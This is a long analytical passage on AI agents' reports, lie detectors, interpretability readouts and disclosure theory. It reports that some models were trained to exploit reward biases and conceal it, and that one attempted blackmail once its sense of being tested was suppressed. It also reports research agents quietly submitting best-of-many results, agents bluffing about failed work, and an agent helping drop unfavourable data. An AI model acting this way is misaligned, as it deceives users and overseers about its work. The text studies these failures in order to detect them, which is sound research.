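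Researchers can test a readout more directly by planting a fact in a model and checking whether the readout reveals it. One test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed biases in the reward system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. The biases came from an invented Oxford study. AI auditors equipped with an autoencoder discovered the cause of the model's odd behavior without seeing its training data. The output of autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the reward system.

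*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also found that results depended on the layer. On several of the models with secret words, an autoencoder revealed the word more reliably from an early layer than from the layer it was trained on. If a secret is missing from a readout, the researcher may have read the wrong layer.

Another test is to change the activations and observe what the model does. Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", and the description of its activations included this. The researchers rewrote the description to mention a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's own activations. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead. This shows that the activations affected the output, but an intervention may not establish that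 a state is a belief when the description calls it one.

That problem arises when researchers ask whether a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, and the descriptions then mentioned testing less often or equally often. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that tracks artificial formatting would change in the same way. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the descriptions revealed less awareness of being tested than the model's own text did, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 positions from responses thousands of tokens long.

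### A separately trained reporter

Dietz and colleagues trained an "honest persona" to review a model's answers. The persona is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that software can switch on and off. The main model answers with the adapter off. The software then switches the adapter on and adds a trigger and an instruction to review the answer. The persona writes a review ending in "pass" or "fail". The main model never receives the review, and training the persona doesn't change the main model's weights. In confession training, by contrast, the same weights produce both the answer and the confession.

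To create training examples, the researchers gave models the same task with two background instructions, one of which encouraged a fault. For an essay review, for instance, one version might include an instruction not to upset the writer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reviews that the persona learned to imitate. It was given both versions, so it had information that someone reading only the answer would lack.

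The main test used a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained to exploit the same kind of fictional biases and deny doing so. Half of the answers under review showed a bias.

| Reviewer | Biased answers flagged | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The altered model, without the persona | 0% | 100% |
| An ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The persona, in its most accurate version | 96.6% | 95.3% |
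| The persona with the adapter off while processing the answer, trained on the ordinary model's answers | 78.0% | 91.5% |
| The same, trained on the altered model's answers | 96.6% | 78.0% |

Some of the persona's reviews named the fictional Oxford study, which an outside reviewer could not have known about. The persona clearly had access to knowledge that questioning the altered model did not bring out. But the persona shares the model's weights, which contain that knowledge, so it might have recognized a bias by rereading the answer, without recovering what the model had computed while writing it. The most accurate version also processes the answer with the adapter on, which slightly changes the activations it reads.

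In a separate experiment with a smaller model, Dietz and colleagues tried to measure how much the persona relied on the model's own reasoning. They swapped the background instructions between answers, which should mislead a persona that relies on surface clues. Accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points when the persona had trained on its own model's answers and by 4.5 points when it had trained on another model's. They attribute the 4.7-point difference to knowledge of the model's actual reasoning, but call the estimate approximate.

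The persona was very poor at detecting invented statistics unless its training included them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a number without representing it as false. If so, even a perfect readout of what the model represents as true or false could not expose the error.

### When most reports are true

Suppose a detector catches 95% of false reports and wrongly flags 1% of true ones, and 1% of all reports are false. Out of 10,000 reports, 100 are false, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 true ones. Only 95 of the 194 flagged reports, or about 49%, are false.

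The table applies this calculation to the published results. The false-alarm rates for the probe in *AgentDecept* are for single turns, but the table treats them as rates for whole reports. This probably makes the probe look better than it is, since a long run has many turns that could set off a false alarm.

| Detector | Bad cases caught | Good cases wrongly flagged | Chance that a flag is right if 50% of cases are bad | Chance that a flag is right if 1% are bad |
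|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 95% | 1% | 99% | 49% |
| Honest persona, most accurate version | 96.6% | 4.7% | 95% | 17% |
| Falsification probe, looser threshold | 56.8% | 2% | 97% | 22% |
| Falsification probe, stricter threshold | 18.9% | 1% | 95% | 16% |

The persona looks excellent when half the answers are bad, but if only 1% were bad, about five in six of its flags would be wrong. A developer who punished every flagged model would then mostly punish honest ones. Flags are more useful for deciding which reports to check. In the example, checking only the 194 flagged reports out of 10,000 would find 95 of the 100 false ones.

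### Offering a readout as evidence

In these studies the overseer took the readouts. This is inspection rather than disclosure, so the unraveling argument doesn't apply to them. An agent might one day attach a clean readout to support its own claim. The theory suggests several conditions for this to work, though none of the sources state them.

Software outside the agent's control would have to take the reading during the run that produced the report, and sign it as a runtime signs a log. Someone other than the agent would also have to choose the tool, the layer and the threshold in advance and record every attempt. A detector that catches 56.8% of false reports gives the other 43% a clean reading. An agent with a false report that could try three times and show only the best result would have an 82% chance of a clean reading, if the attempts were independent.

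False reports must also rarely produce clean readings. A user who thinks a report has a 20% chance of being false could lower that estimate to about 1% after a clean reading from the detector in the example. With the stricter probe in *AgentDecept*, the estimate would fall only to about 17%, because that probe misses most false reports.

In 2025, Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave found that training with a lie detector could make a model honest or leave it deceptive, depending on the detector's accuracy and the training method. A developer who uses a detector in training therefore needs separate evidence that the detector still works on the finished model.

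Even if all these conditions held, a clean reading would show only that the agent believed its report, as with any lie detector. The user would still need the log to check whether the report was true.

### Trusting the developer's tool

Most users can't take a reading themselves because, as Dietz and colleagues point out, people who use a model through a company's online interface have no access to its internal state. If the company tells them that a readout found no deception, they have to trust that it chose a suitable tool and threshold and examined the model they are using. Anthropic has released code and autoencoders for several open models, so outsiders can test the method, but this doesn't let them verify a reading from Claude.

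An autoencoder writes about 500 tokens (words or word fragments) for each activation vector it describes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every position in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Somebody has to select which parts of a long transcript to read, and a developer could select those least likely to look bad. An independent auditor could prevent this by choosing positions at random after the agent had submitted its report. If the developer offers no readout at all, users can't infer much about the agent's work, since the agent may have had no way to supply one.

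### Whether readouts work outside tests

The best argument for readouts is that a model needs its activations to do its work and doesn't write them for a reader. Training also usually scores only the output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbalizer may therefore report honestly even when the model it describes would not. But a model can partly control what a readout shows. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, "orange" rose to the top of the lens's list. Models told to ignore a subject kept it off the list only part of the time.

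The main doubt is whether results from models with planted secrets apply to models in ordinary use. Karvonen and colleagues describe their tests as simplified and narrow, because the training that planted each secret changed little else about the model. Šekrst and Geld point out that a deployed model has no planted objective to check a readout against, so researchers can't confirm the readouts they care about most. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that all deceptive reasoning passes through the representations their lens can read. They suggest that a well-practiced bad behavior might not, in which case the readout would show nothing wrong while the model misbehaved.

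Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. In the blackmail scenario, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed Sonnet 4.5's representations of words such as "fake" and "fictional". The model then attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. If recognizing a test can change a model's behavior, it could also change its activations, so a detector's error rates in tests may poorly predict its error rates in use.

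## Receivers who cannot check or do not draw the inference

Few users can take a readout, but many could open a log or follow a link. Unraveling also depends on what they do with the evidence. A user may be unable to read it, may find that checking takes more time than it saves, or may read everything correctly and still not treat silence as bad news. In each case the user accepts a report they should have doubted more, but the remedies differ. A clearer log, for example, helps with the first problem but not with the last, where the user doesn't ask why a log is missing.

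### When only some users can read the evidence

In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure in Markets with Informed and Uninformed Customers*, Fishman and Hagerty (2003) dropped the usual assumption that every customer understands what a seller discloses. They showed that sellers may not disclose voluntarily if too few customers understand the disclosure.

The coding agent can illustrate one way this happens, in a simpler setting than a market with prices. Suppose the agent sends the same report to many users, only some of whom can read a test log, and attaching the log lowers its payoff by 0.6 points. The other users see only whether a log is attached. If its presence alone raised their estimate of the work's quality, an agent with poor work could attach its failing log and gain from everyone who couldn't read it. So they estimate the quality at 3 with or without a log, and the agent gains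 only from users who can read the log. The table starts with every agent silent and follows the chain until it stops.

| Users who can read the log | Type 5's average gain when it discloses first | Who discloses in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 points | 3, 4 and 5 |
| 50% | 1 point | 4 and 5 |
| 35% | 0.7 points | 5 |
| 20% | 0.4 points | Nobody |

When only one user in five can read the log, attaching it isn't worthwhile even for an agent whose work is perfect. No agent therefore attaches one, and the expert users who could have read it lose too.

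In the standard model, where every customer understands, a law that requires disclosure has no role, because either sellers disclose anyway or nobody prefers the law. Fishman and Hagerty found that when sellers don't disclose because too few customers understand, a requirement benefits the customers who understand, harms the seller, and doesn't affect the other customers. They therefore expected such laws where information is hard to understand. By the same reasoning, requiring coding agents to attach full logs would help professional programmers and not affect most other users.

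Simpler evidence may help those other users more. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* reports an experiment in which participants could delegate tasks, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, to AI systems of varying quality. Showing each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, improved their choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. Participants who saw both facts avoided the bad systems but delegated only about 58% of predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time, losing about 20% compared with delegating everything. The researchers ran this full-disclosure condition only in the market with the most bad systems, so it isn't a clean test of whether more information is worse. But it shows that people can underuse a good system even when they understand the proof of its quality.

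### When checking costs more than it saves

Suppose a user can read the evidence, but doing so takes time *c*. Acting on a false claim costs *L*, and the user thinks the claim is false with probability *p*. If a check always exposes a false claim, it saves *pL* on average, so checking pays only when

*p* > *c*/*L*

If a check takes 5 minutes and accepting a false report wastes an hour, checking is worthwhile only when the chance that a report is false exceeds 5/60, or about 8%. A user who receives 100 reports, 5 of them false, would need 500 minutes to check them all but would lose only 300 minutes by accepting them all, so it is sensible to accept all 100, including the false ones. If a false report would take a 40-hour week to repair, the same check is worthwhile above about 0.2%.

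The threshold for checking is higher for users with less expertise. A novice who needs 20 minutes to check a claim and catches only half of the false ones should check only if the chance of falsehood exceeds 67%, which is almost never the case. This user is in nearly the same position as someone who can't read the evidence.

If nobody checks a signed log, a fake one has the same effect, so attaching a log becomes cheap talk.

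The person who decides whether to check often bears only part of the loss. If an employee would lose 15 minutes of the hour and the employer the rest, the employee's threshold for checking is one in three. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict more fully, with a worker who chooses how much to delegate to AI and how hard to check the results. In its main numerical example, the AI gets 65% of tasks right and the worker 75%. A worker who finds the task moderately tiring and is poor at spotting the AI's errors gets a payoff of 2 from doing the task and 3.1 from handing it to the AI unchecked. That choice lowers the employer's payoff from 6.75 to 4.9. A worker who is much better at spotting errors would check, catch about 40% of them, and leave the employer with a payoff of 7.3.

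Neither worker in this model is lazy or overconfident. Payoffs rise or fall in proportion to the share of work delegated, so the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. A small difference in skill can switch a worker's best choice between the two. Huang and colleagues conclude that failures of oversight can therefore appear suddenly, without any change in attitude. An employer who sees such failures might do better to make checking easier than to lecture staff about trust. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues similarly about investment that as AI output becomes cheap, the ability to trust it becomes the limiting factor, and logs and records of near misses gain value because they reduce the cost of human checking.

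### Why some false claims survive

So far we have assumed that the chance of a claim being false is fixed, but a sender that responds to checking will change it. Training can produce such a sender if graders check some claims and accept others unchecked.

Suppose 20% of the coding agent's jobs fail, and the agent knows which. After a failure, it can admit the problem or claim success. It gains *g* if the user accepts a false claim and loses *f* if the user catches it. Neither response can last if the agent always chooses it. If the agent always admitted failure, the user would stop checking, and the agent could then gain *g* by making a false claim. If it always claimed success, 20% of its claims would be false, so the user would check every one and the agent would lose *f* after each failure.

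In equilibrium, the agent makes just enough false claims that the user is indifferent between checking and not checking. If a check takes 5 minutes and an unchecked false claim loses the user an hour, one in twelve claims of success is false, so the agent claims success after 36% of its failures. The user checks a share *g*/(*g* + *f*) of the claims, which is half if the gain *g* and the penalty *f* are equal.

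In this model, cutting the time a check takes to one minute lowers the share of false claims from one in twelve to one in sixty, and the agent then bluffs after 7% of its failures. A harsher penalty doesn't lower the share. If the penalty for being caught is nine times the gain from a successful bluff, the user checks 10% of claims instead of 50%, and one claim in twelve is still false.

A reliable agent creates a different problem. If only 5% of its jobs fail, the user never has a reason to check, so the agent can claim success every time, even when it has failed.

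A company that commits to random checks can escape this equilibrium. If the gain and the penalty are equal, checking slightly more than half of all claims makes bluffing unprofitable. That takes an average of about 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with the 5 minutes the user loses in the equilibrium, whether by checking or by acting on false claims. Here a harsher penalty does help, since with the nine-to-one penalty the company needs to check just over 10% of claims, at an average of about 30 seconds per claim. The company must keep checking even when it finds no bluffs.

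### What providers gain from cues of trust

Hila argues that AI companies may gain more by making output look trustworthy than by making it easier to check. Companies earn money from subscriptions and use. If users could easily tell reliable from unreliable output, competition would reward companies for helping them check. But the output itself contains cues of competence, such as fluent and confident text. If these cues raise use as effectively as real evidence, a company has little reason to supply the evidence.

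The *c*/*L* model gives another reason why a company that watches complaints and cancellations might prefer a reassuring cue to a faster way of checking. Suppose a user suspects that 10% of reports are false and therefore checks them. If a cue lowers the suspicion to 5%, the user stops checking and doesn't notice the errors. If a tool cuts the check to one minute, the user checks even at 5% and finds errors that count against the company.

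Legal risk also discourages disclosure. According to *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), a company that documents its system's limits shows regulators, plaintiffs and competitors the system's weaknesses, while a competitor that publishes little avoids these risks. The paper proposes independent certification as a remedy, which would let buyers reward trustworthy systems.

These arguments are about incentives, not data on what companies choose, and they don't fit every case. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, even though this did not make the model look more trustworthy. The arguments also seem weaker for business customers, who may run an agent's code within minutes and cancel a large contract if it fails. They are stronger for someone who asks a chatbot about a medical symptom and never finds out whether the answer was right.

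### An experiment on silence

A user who can easily read the evidence may still fail to ask why it is missing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested this at Harvard Business School with a game almost identical to the coding agent's. In the main sessions, 324 subjects played 45 rounds in anonymous pairs that changed between rounds. A computer drew a whole number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and showed it to the sender, who could report it or stay silent. The receiver then guessed the number, in steps of a half. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, receivers earned more when it was accurate, and everyone knew this. Senders couldn't lie and reports took no effort to read, so the game isolates what receivers infer from silence.

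In theory, every sender with a 2 or higher should report it, and receivers should take silence to mean 1. Senders reported 4 and 5 more than 90% of the time, and 3 more than 80% of the time. But they reported 2 only 44.5% of the time, and 1 only 11% of the time, because of how receivers guessed.

| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Changing roles, no feedback | Changing roles, feedback after each round |
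|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 114 | 120 | 90 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
| Average number the silent senders held | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess, last 15 rounds | 2.18 | 2.09 | 1.50 |
| Average number held, last 15 rounds | 1.59 | 1.67 | 1.46 |

Without feedback, receivers guessed about 2.25 when a sender stayed silent, so a sender with a 2 did slightly better by saying nothing. Senders seem to have understood this. When the researchers later asked them what receivers had guessed, their answers averaged 2.27 and 2.14 in the two groups without feedback, close to the actual guesses. Receivers understood senders less well. They thought senders with a 2 had reported it 27% to 32% of the time, depending on the group, when the true rates were 42% to 50%, so they overestimated how often silence hid a middling number.

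Jin and colleagues estimated each receiver's beliefs from the guesses and found that most receivers were near one of two extremes, a split that the averages don't show. These receivers either fully accounted for the senders' motives or treated silence as if it carried no information. A sender who faces both groups can profit from the second, even though the first understands why the sender is silent.

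Several plausible remedies failed. Multiplying the stakes by ten left receivers' percentage losses about the same, although senders' losses fell. Experience as a sender didn't make people skeptical as receivers. After the 45 rounds, the researchers showed some subjects how often senders in their session had reported each number, which gave them enough information to work out what silence meant. Over the next five rounds, their guesses after silence didn't fall significantly and, if anything, rose.

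Guesses improved when subjects learned the true number after each round, whether or not the sender had reported it. Those who had guessed too high tended to guess lower the next time. In the last 15 rounds, their guesses averaged 1.50 and the true numbers averaged 1.46, and senders came closer to reporting every number except 1.

AI users rarely get feedback like that. Someone who accepts an unsupported report learns that it was wrong only if the failure becomes visible, which may happen weeks later, when nobody remembers that the report came without a log. Jin and colleagues note that buyers find out at once whether a cereal is crunchy but can't easily learn how clean a restaurant's kitchen is. Users likewise notice immediately when code crashes on its first run, but readers who miss one invented finding in a literature summary could go on trusting unsupported summaries for years. The failure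 of the session statistics is also discouraging for efforts to teach skepticism by publishing error rates, although five rounds gave subjects little time to use the statistics.

### What citations do to trust

Research on AI answers suggests that people respond more to the presence of evidence than to its content. For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 people in March 2024 to ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to web pages that a search engine had found for that answer, while others saw pages picked at random from those found for earlier participants' questions.

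Readers trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, though random citations raised trust less than valid ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. The chatbot wrote every answer before the software added any citations, so the higher ratings can't reflect better answers. Unlike a relevant page, a random page gives the reader nothing to check.

Participants used the mouse to check the citations on only 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or 9.8%, and more than half of those who saw citations never checked any. In the model of the bluffing agent, a checking rate of about 10% deters false claims only if the sender loses at least nine times as much when caught as it gains from a successful bluff. A chatbot's maker is unlikely to lose that much when one reader finds a bad link.

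Trust was lower among participants who checked. Checking may have revealed bad citations, but people who already doubted an answer may also have been more likely to check it. Ding and colleagues favor the second explanation, but the experiment can't separate the two because participants decided for themselves when to check.

A preregistered experiment with a large, nationally representative US sample found the same effect for AI search results. Links and citations raised trust even when they were wrong or invented. Highlighting that showed how confident the AI was in its conclusions made people less willing to trust and share the results, whether the stated confidence was high or low.

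That second result is awkward for the unraveling argument, which requires that a sender with good news gain by revealing it. If an assistant loses trust by honestly reporting high confidence, it does better to leave that information out, and the unraveling never starts. These readers also reward invented citations, which matters in practice because earlier audits showed that cited pages often fail to support the claims attached to them.

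### AI systems as receivers

AI agents increasingly read reports from other agents, so they are receivers too. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested how ten models respond to evidence about security. Each model played an agent selling an invention and had to decide how much of it to reveal to a potential investor's agent. Revealing everything is safe inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that in this case would delete the conversation if the two sides made no deal. In two of the four scenarios, the model could also call a tool that reported whether a hardware attestation had confirmed this protection. Over 2,000 runs, a judge model scored how much of the invention each reply revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything.

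| What the model was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in a secure environment | 0.303 |
| It is in a secure environment | 0.445 |
| It is in a secure environment, and the attestation passes | 0.468 |
| It is in a secure environment, and the attestation fails | 0.091 |

The bare claim of security raised disclosure by 0.142, and the proof added only 0.023. On average, then, these models responded mostly to cheap talk, when hard evidence should have had the larger effect. But the models differed widely. A passing attestation raised disclosure in seven models, and more than doubled it in Claude Sonnet 4.6. It lowered disclosure in the other three, by about 71% in both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A failing attestation lowered disclosure in all ten, by between 40% and 99%. Average disclosure was then even lower than when the models were told they had no protection, which makes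 sense if a failed check also reveals that someone made a false claim.

The attestations were simulated, and disclosure is an indirect measure of belief. Merely mentioning a security check may have made some models more cautious about everything. The experiment also provides little evidence about silence, because models that received only the claim could not ask for proof, so nobody had refused to provide it.

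*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) tested whether AI buyers can infer a seller's motives. Copies of GPT-5.1 played experts and customers in a market like car repair, where the customer doesn't know whether the problem is big or small. A big repair costs the expert 6 and a small one costs 2. In one version, customers could verify which repair they had received, so experts couldn't charge for a big repair after doing a small one. Customers could then infer an expert's intentions from the prices. An expert who charges 7 for a big repair and 3 for a small one earns 1 either way, so they have no reason to do the wrong repair. An expert who charges 7 and 5 earns more from the small repair, so they have an incentive to do it every time, even when the problem is big.

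The AI customers looked at whether prices were low and ignored what the markups implied, although GPT-5.1 had answered all the comprehension questions correctly. Over 16 rounds more customers entered the market, but experts kept cheating unless their instructions told them to care about others. Making the repair verifiable gave no better results than leaving the market unregulated. The customers didn't ask what the other side gains, which skepticism about silence also requires, though this isn't a disclosure game. Feedback had fixed the problem for the students at Harvard, but it didn't here, even though the customers learned their own payoffs after every round.

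### Delegating the check to another model

People who check too rarely because it takes too long could have a second model do it. Hila includes such verification loops among the remedies for users but doesn't test them. Their main advantage is that a model can check every report. If a person checks 10% of claims, the penalty must be more than nine times the gain from bluffing to deter it. If a model checks every claim and catches 87% of the false ones, the penalty need only be about 15% of the gain, or about two-thirds if the model catches 60%.

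Deterrence doesn't prevent honest mistakes, so the user also needs to know how far to trust a clean verdict. In Yang and colleagues' study, 37% of coding agents' reports contained false or unsupported claims, of which GPT-6 Astra missed about 40% with a simple prompt and a guided detector missed 13%. If those rates apply to whole reports and the checker never flags an accurate one, the chance that a report with a clean verdict still contains such a claim is 19% with the simple prompt and 7% with the guided detector. A user who rechecks by hand whenever that chance exceeds about 8% would have to recheck after the simple prompt, so only the guided detector would save work.

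A second checker adds less if it tends to miss the same false claims as the first. Two independent checkers that each miss 13% of false claims would together miss under 2%, but two copies of the same model might together miss nearly 13%. A developer who trains an agent against a fixed checker may also teach the agent which false claims get through. And if the agent's provider supplies the checker, the user is relying on a company that may prefer reassuring verdicts.

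Bottazzi and Park's results suggest using a checking model mainly to find faults, since all ten models reacted to a failed attestation but disagreed about a passing one. Ordinary code can handle the inference from silence by scoring any report without a log as a failure. This rule doesn't require insight into the sender's motives or feedback to learn from, but it marks good work as a failure if the agent never had a log to attach.

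## Receivers who do not know what is withheld

Scoring every missing log as a failure is fair only if every agent has a log to attach. If some agents have none, that score is unfair to them, but any higher score will overrate agents that are hiding bad work.

### Senders who may have nothing to show

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, when releasing it would not change the company's earnings. One explanation is that investors can't be sure the manager has any such information. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, found that this doubt leads to partial disclosure.

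Suppose the quality of the coding agent's work can be any number from 0 to 1, all equally likely. With probability *p*, the agent has a record that proves the quality. Otherwise, it has no record and knows no more about the quality than the user does. Attaching a record takes no effort, but an agent without a record can't prove that it has none.

Let *t* be the user's estimate after silence. An agent with a record attaches it if the quality is above *t*, so two groups stay silent. Agents without a record make up a share 1 − *p* of all agents, and their quality averages ½. Agents hiding a record make up a share *pt*, and their quality averages *t*/2. The user's estimate must equal the average over both groups:

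*t* = [(1 − *p*) × ½ + *pt* × *t*/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pt*]

This simplifies to *pt*² + 2(1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*) = 0, and the positive solution is

*t* = √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*))

| Chance that an agent holds a record | Lowest quality it discloses | Agents that stay silent | Silent agents that are hiding a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

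If every agent holds a record, the threshold is 0 and unraveling is complete. But even a small doubt about whether an agent holds a record greatly increases silence, because the share of silent agents is √(1 − *p*). When only 1 agent in 100 lacks a record, 10 in 100 stay silent. To reduce silence to 1%, all but 1 agent in 10,000 would need a record.

Smith proves that there is always exactly one such threshold and that it lies below the average quality. Agents with bad records gain by passing for agents with no records, whose work is average but is underrated as a result. At *p* = 90%, the work of agents with no records averages 0.5, but the user rates it 0.24. Smith also shows that if quality follows a bell curve, the chance of disclosure doesn't depend on the curve's average or spread. So users who already know that one agent is better than another shouldn't expect the better one to disclose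 more often.

Withheld evidence sometimes comes out later. As Kwon describes, managers may disclose poor results after investors learn bad news elsewhere, to show that things are less bad than investors fear. Suppose half of all agents hold a record, and a user unexpectedly learns from a colleague that one agent's quality is below 0.5. The disclosure threshold for that agent drops from 0.41 to 0.21, so if its quality is 0.3, it now discloses the record it had withheld. If the record is older than the agent's first report, the user also learns that the agent withheld it.

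These calculations assume that the agent always wants a higher estimate. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2017) allows the two parties' interests to overlap and shows that full disclosure is still never an equilibrium when the receiver doesn't know whether the sender is informed. But a sender whose interests mostly match the receiver's reveals very bad news and hides moderately bad news. On the earlier scale from 1 to 5, suppose the agent holds a record half the time and does best when the estimate is half a point above the truth. Silence then leads to an estimate of about 2.8. An agent with quality 2 prefers that to an estimate of 2, but an agent with quality 1 discloses because 2.8 is too far above the truth. A user who took silence to mean the worst would assume a quality of 1, but only agents with quality 2 hide a record.

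### When an agent says it did not check

In this model, the receiver cannot verify the claim "I did not run the tests", and an agent whose tests failed can make it too. How much the receiver should believe it depends on how often agents run the tests. If the tests take seconds and agents run them 99% of the time, nine in ten agents that make this claim are hiding a result. If agents can run them only half the time, about three in ten are.

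The same reasoning applies when a model answers "I don't know." Experiments described earlier found that models knew little about their own behavioral tendencies, so a model that says it doesn't know how often it makes a certain mistake is probably right. The same answer about a command it has just run deserves much less trust, since it had access to the output. Smith adds that the uninformed group can also represent managers who have information but don't care about the share price. By analogy, the group would include agents that omit good results because their training never rewarded showing them.

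### The best of several runs

In Dye's model the sender has one record or none, but an agent that can repeat a test may have many records and show only one that passed. The pass is then weaker evidence, even though the log is genuine. Suppose a good agent passes the test 90% of the time and a poor one 30%, and each shows a single passing log if it has one.

| Runs | Good agents with a pass to show | Poor agents with a pass to show | Likelihood ratio | User's belief that the agent is good, starting from 50% |
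|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 3 | 75% |
| 2 | 99% | 51% | 1.9 | 66% |
| 5 | Almost 100% | 83% | 1.2 | 55% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 97% | 1.03 | 51% |

The 83% in the table is 1 − 0.7⁵, since a poor agent has nothing to show only if all five runs fail.

The user could ask for more passes, but would still need to know how many times the agent ran the test to interpret them. Three passes favor the good agent 6 to 1 if each agent ran the test five times, but only 1.04 to 1 if each ran it twenty times.

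Citations raise the same problem. Suppose each study of a question supports a claim 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. If only three studies exist and all support the claim, they favor it 64 to 1. If a research assistant found twenty studies and cited three that support the claim, the citations favor it only about 1.3 to 1, even if the assistant quoted all three accurately.

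A large body of evidence is harder to fake by omitting results. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) models a sender who can drop any part of a large dataset while the receiver doesn't know its original size. In the coding example, a poor agent would need about 3,000 runs to be able to show 1,000 with 900 passes. A user who knows that the agent didn't have time for 3,000 runs can rule out this kind of selection.

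Restricting which results the agent can drop also helps. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023) analyzes a sender who can prove each result but can't prove that it has shown them all. Under the paper's "continuous disclosure" rule, a sender who shows one result must also show all the earlier ones. An agent under this rule can't skip a failed first run, so a pass on the first run favors the good agent 3 to 1 however many runs followed. Jiang considers the opposite case, the hedge fund that can drop only its earliest returns. In equilibrium the fund may show some early losses it could have cut, and investors don't mark it down for them. A longer record is harder to match because funds with short records can't produce one.

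### Suspicion about hidden experiments

*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who runs one experiment in public, can then run more in private, and shows only the results it likes. If the receiver knows the maximum number of extra experiments, the sender can run that many, even uninformative ones, and show them all to prove that it hid nothing. An agent with a budget of exactly five test runs could do the same by attaching five logs.

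When the receiver doesn't know how much the sender could disclose, suspicion can hurt the sender. In an example adapted from theirs, a user rejects a program if the chance that it is sound is below one third, accepts it subject to review if the chance is between one third and two thirds, and accepts it outright if the chance is higher. The agent gets 0, 2 and 3 points respectively. A public test leaves the chance at one half, so the agent should get 2 points. But the agent might also be able to run a decisive test in private and show the result only if it is good. If the user thinks it more likely than not that the agent could do this, the lack of a good result lowers the chance below one third, and the user rejects the program even if the agent had no way to run the second test.

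A public test that leaves the chance at three quarters doesn't raise this suspicion, since the agent already gets 3 points and would gain nothing from another test. Dai and colleagues also find that the sender can avoid almost all the loss when the receiver is nearly certain of the maximum. A published limit on runs could therefore help honest agents as well as users.

### Selection by research agents and developers

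Some AI research agents select results in this way. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a case study by Owen called InnovationEval, in which agents repeated nearly the same training run many times and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they knew about it. Little of the claimed improvement remained without the selection that went beyond what the task's rules allowed.

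By contrast, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reviewed the code and raw model calls from two case studies and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents started with more marketable claims but dropped them in favor of negative results. There are too few cases of either kind to tell how common selective reporting is.

Sometimes the user wants the AI to leave out unfavorable evidence. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff compare versions of a product. In several sessions, experimenters wanted positive results and the agent went along, recommending steps such as removing data from unfavorable days. This misleads the colleague who reads the final report, while the user has no reason to object.

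Developers can also select which results to disclose. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the Chatbot Arena leaderboard let a few companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) found that one contested claim on an archived leaderboard holds up if the provider tried five variants but not if it tried twenty.

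Choosing the best of several attempts can still be good practice. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) finds that a few attempts are enough to pick a good program if someone first checks that each attempt followed the rules. It also finds that ranking coding agents takes tens of runs. A user who needs one working program is better off with the best of five attempts, as long as they don't treat its score as the agent's usual performance.

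### Omissions without a motive

An agent can also leave out something important when it gains nothing by doing so. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (Li, Oh and colleagues, 2026) studied customer-service agents for a simulated shop and airline. In one conversation, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose that was part of a larger order, but the shop could cancel only whole orders. One version of the agent explained this, and the customer decided not to cancel. Another version, which had to write private notes before each step, asked only for the reason for cancelling. The customer confirmed without knowing that the other items would be cancelled too.

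To test whether such omissions caused failures, the researchers matched failed conversations with successful ones on the same task. They added the missing information to the agent's reply, then let the conversation continue. This corrected the agent's first wrong change to the records in 11.7% of cases, compared with 6.1% when they only made the reply longer. The final outcome hardly improved, recovering in 20.3% of cases compared with 19.0%. In failed conversations, the agent most often left out a correction of the customer's misunderstanding or a rule that limited the customer's options.

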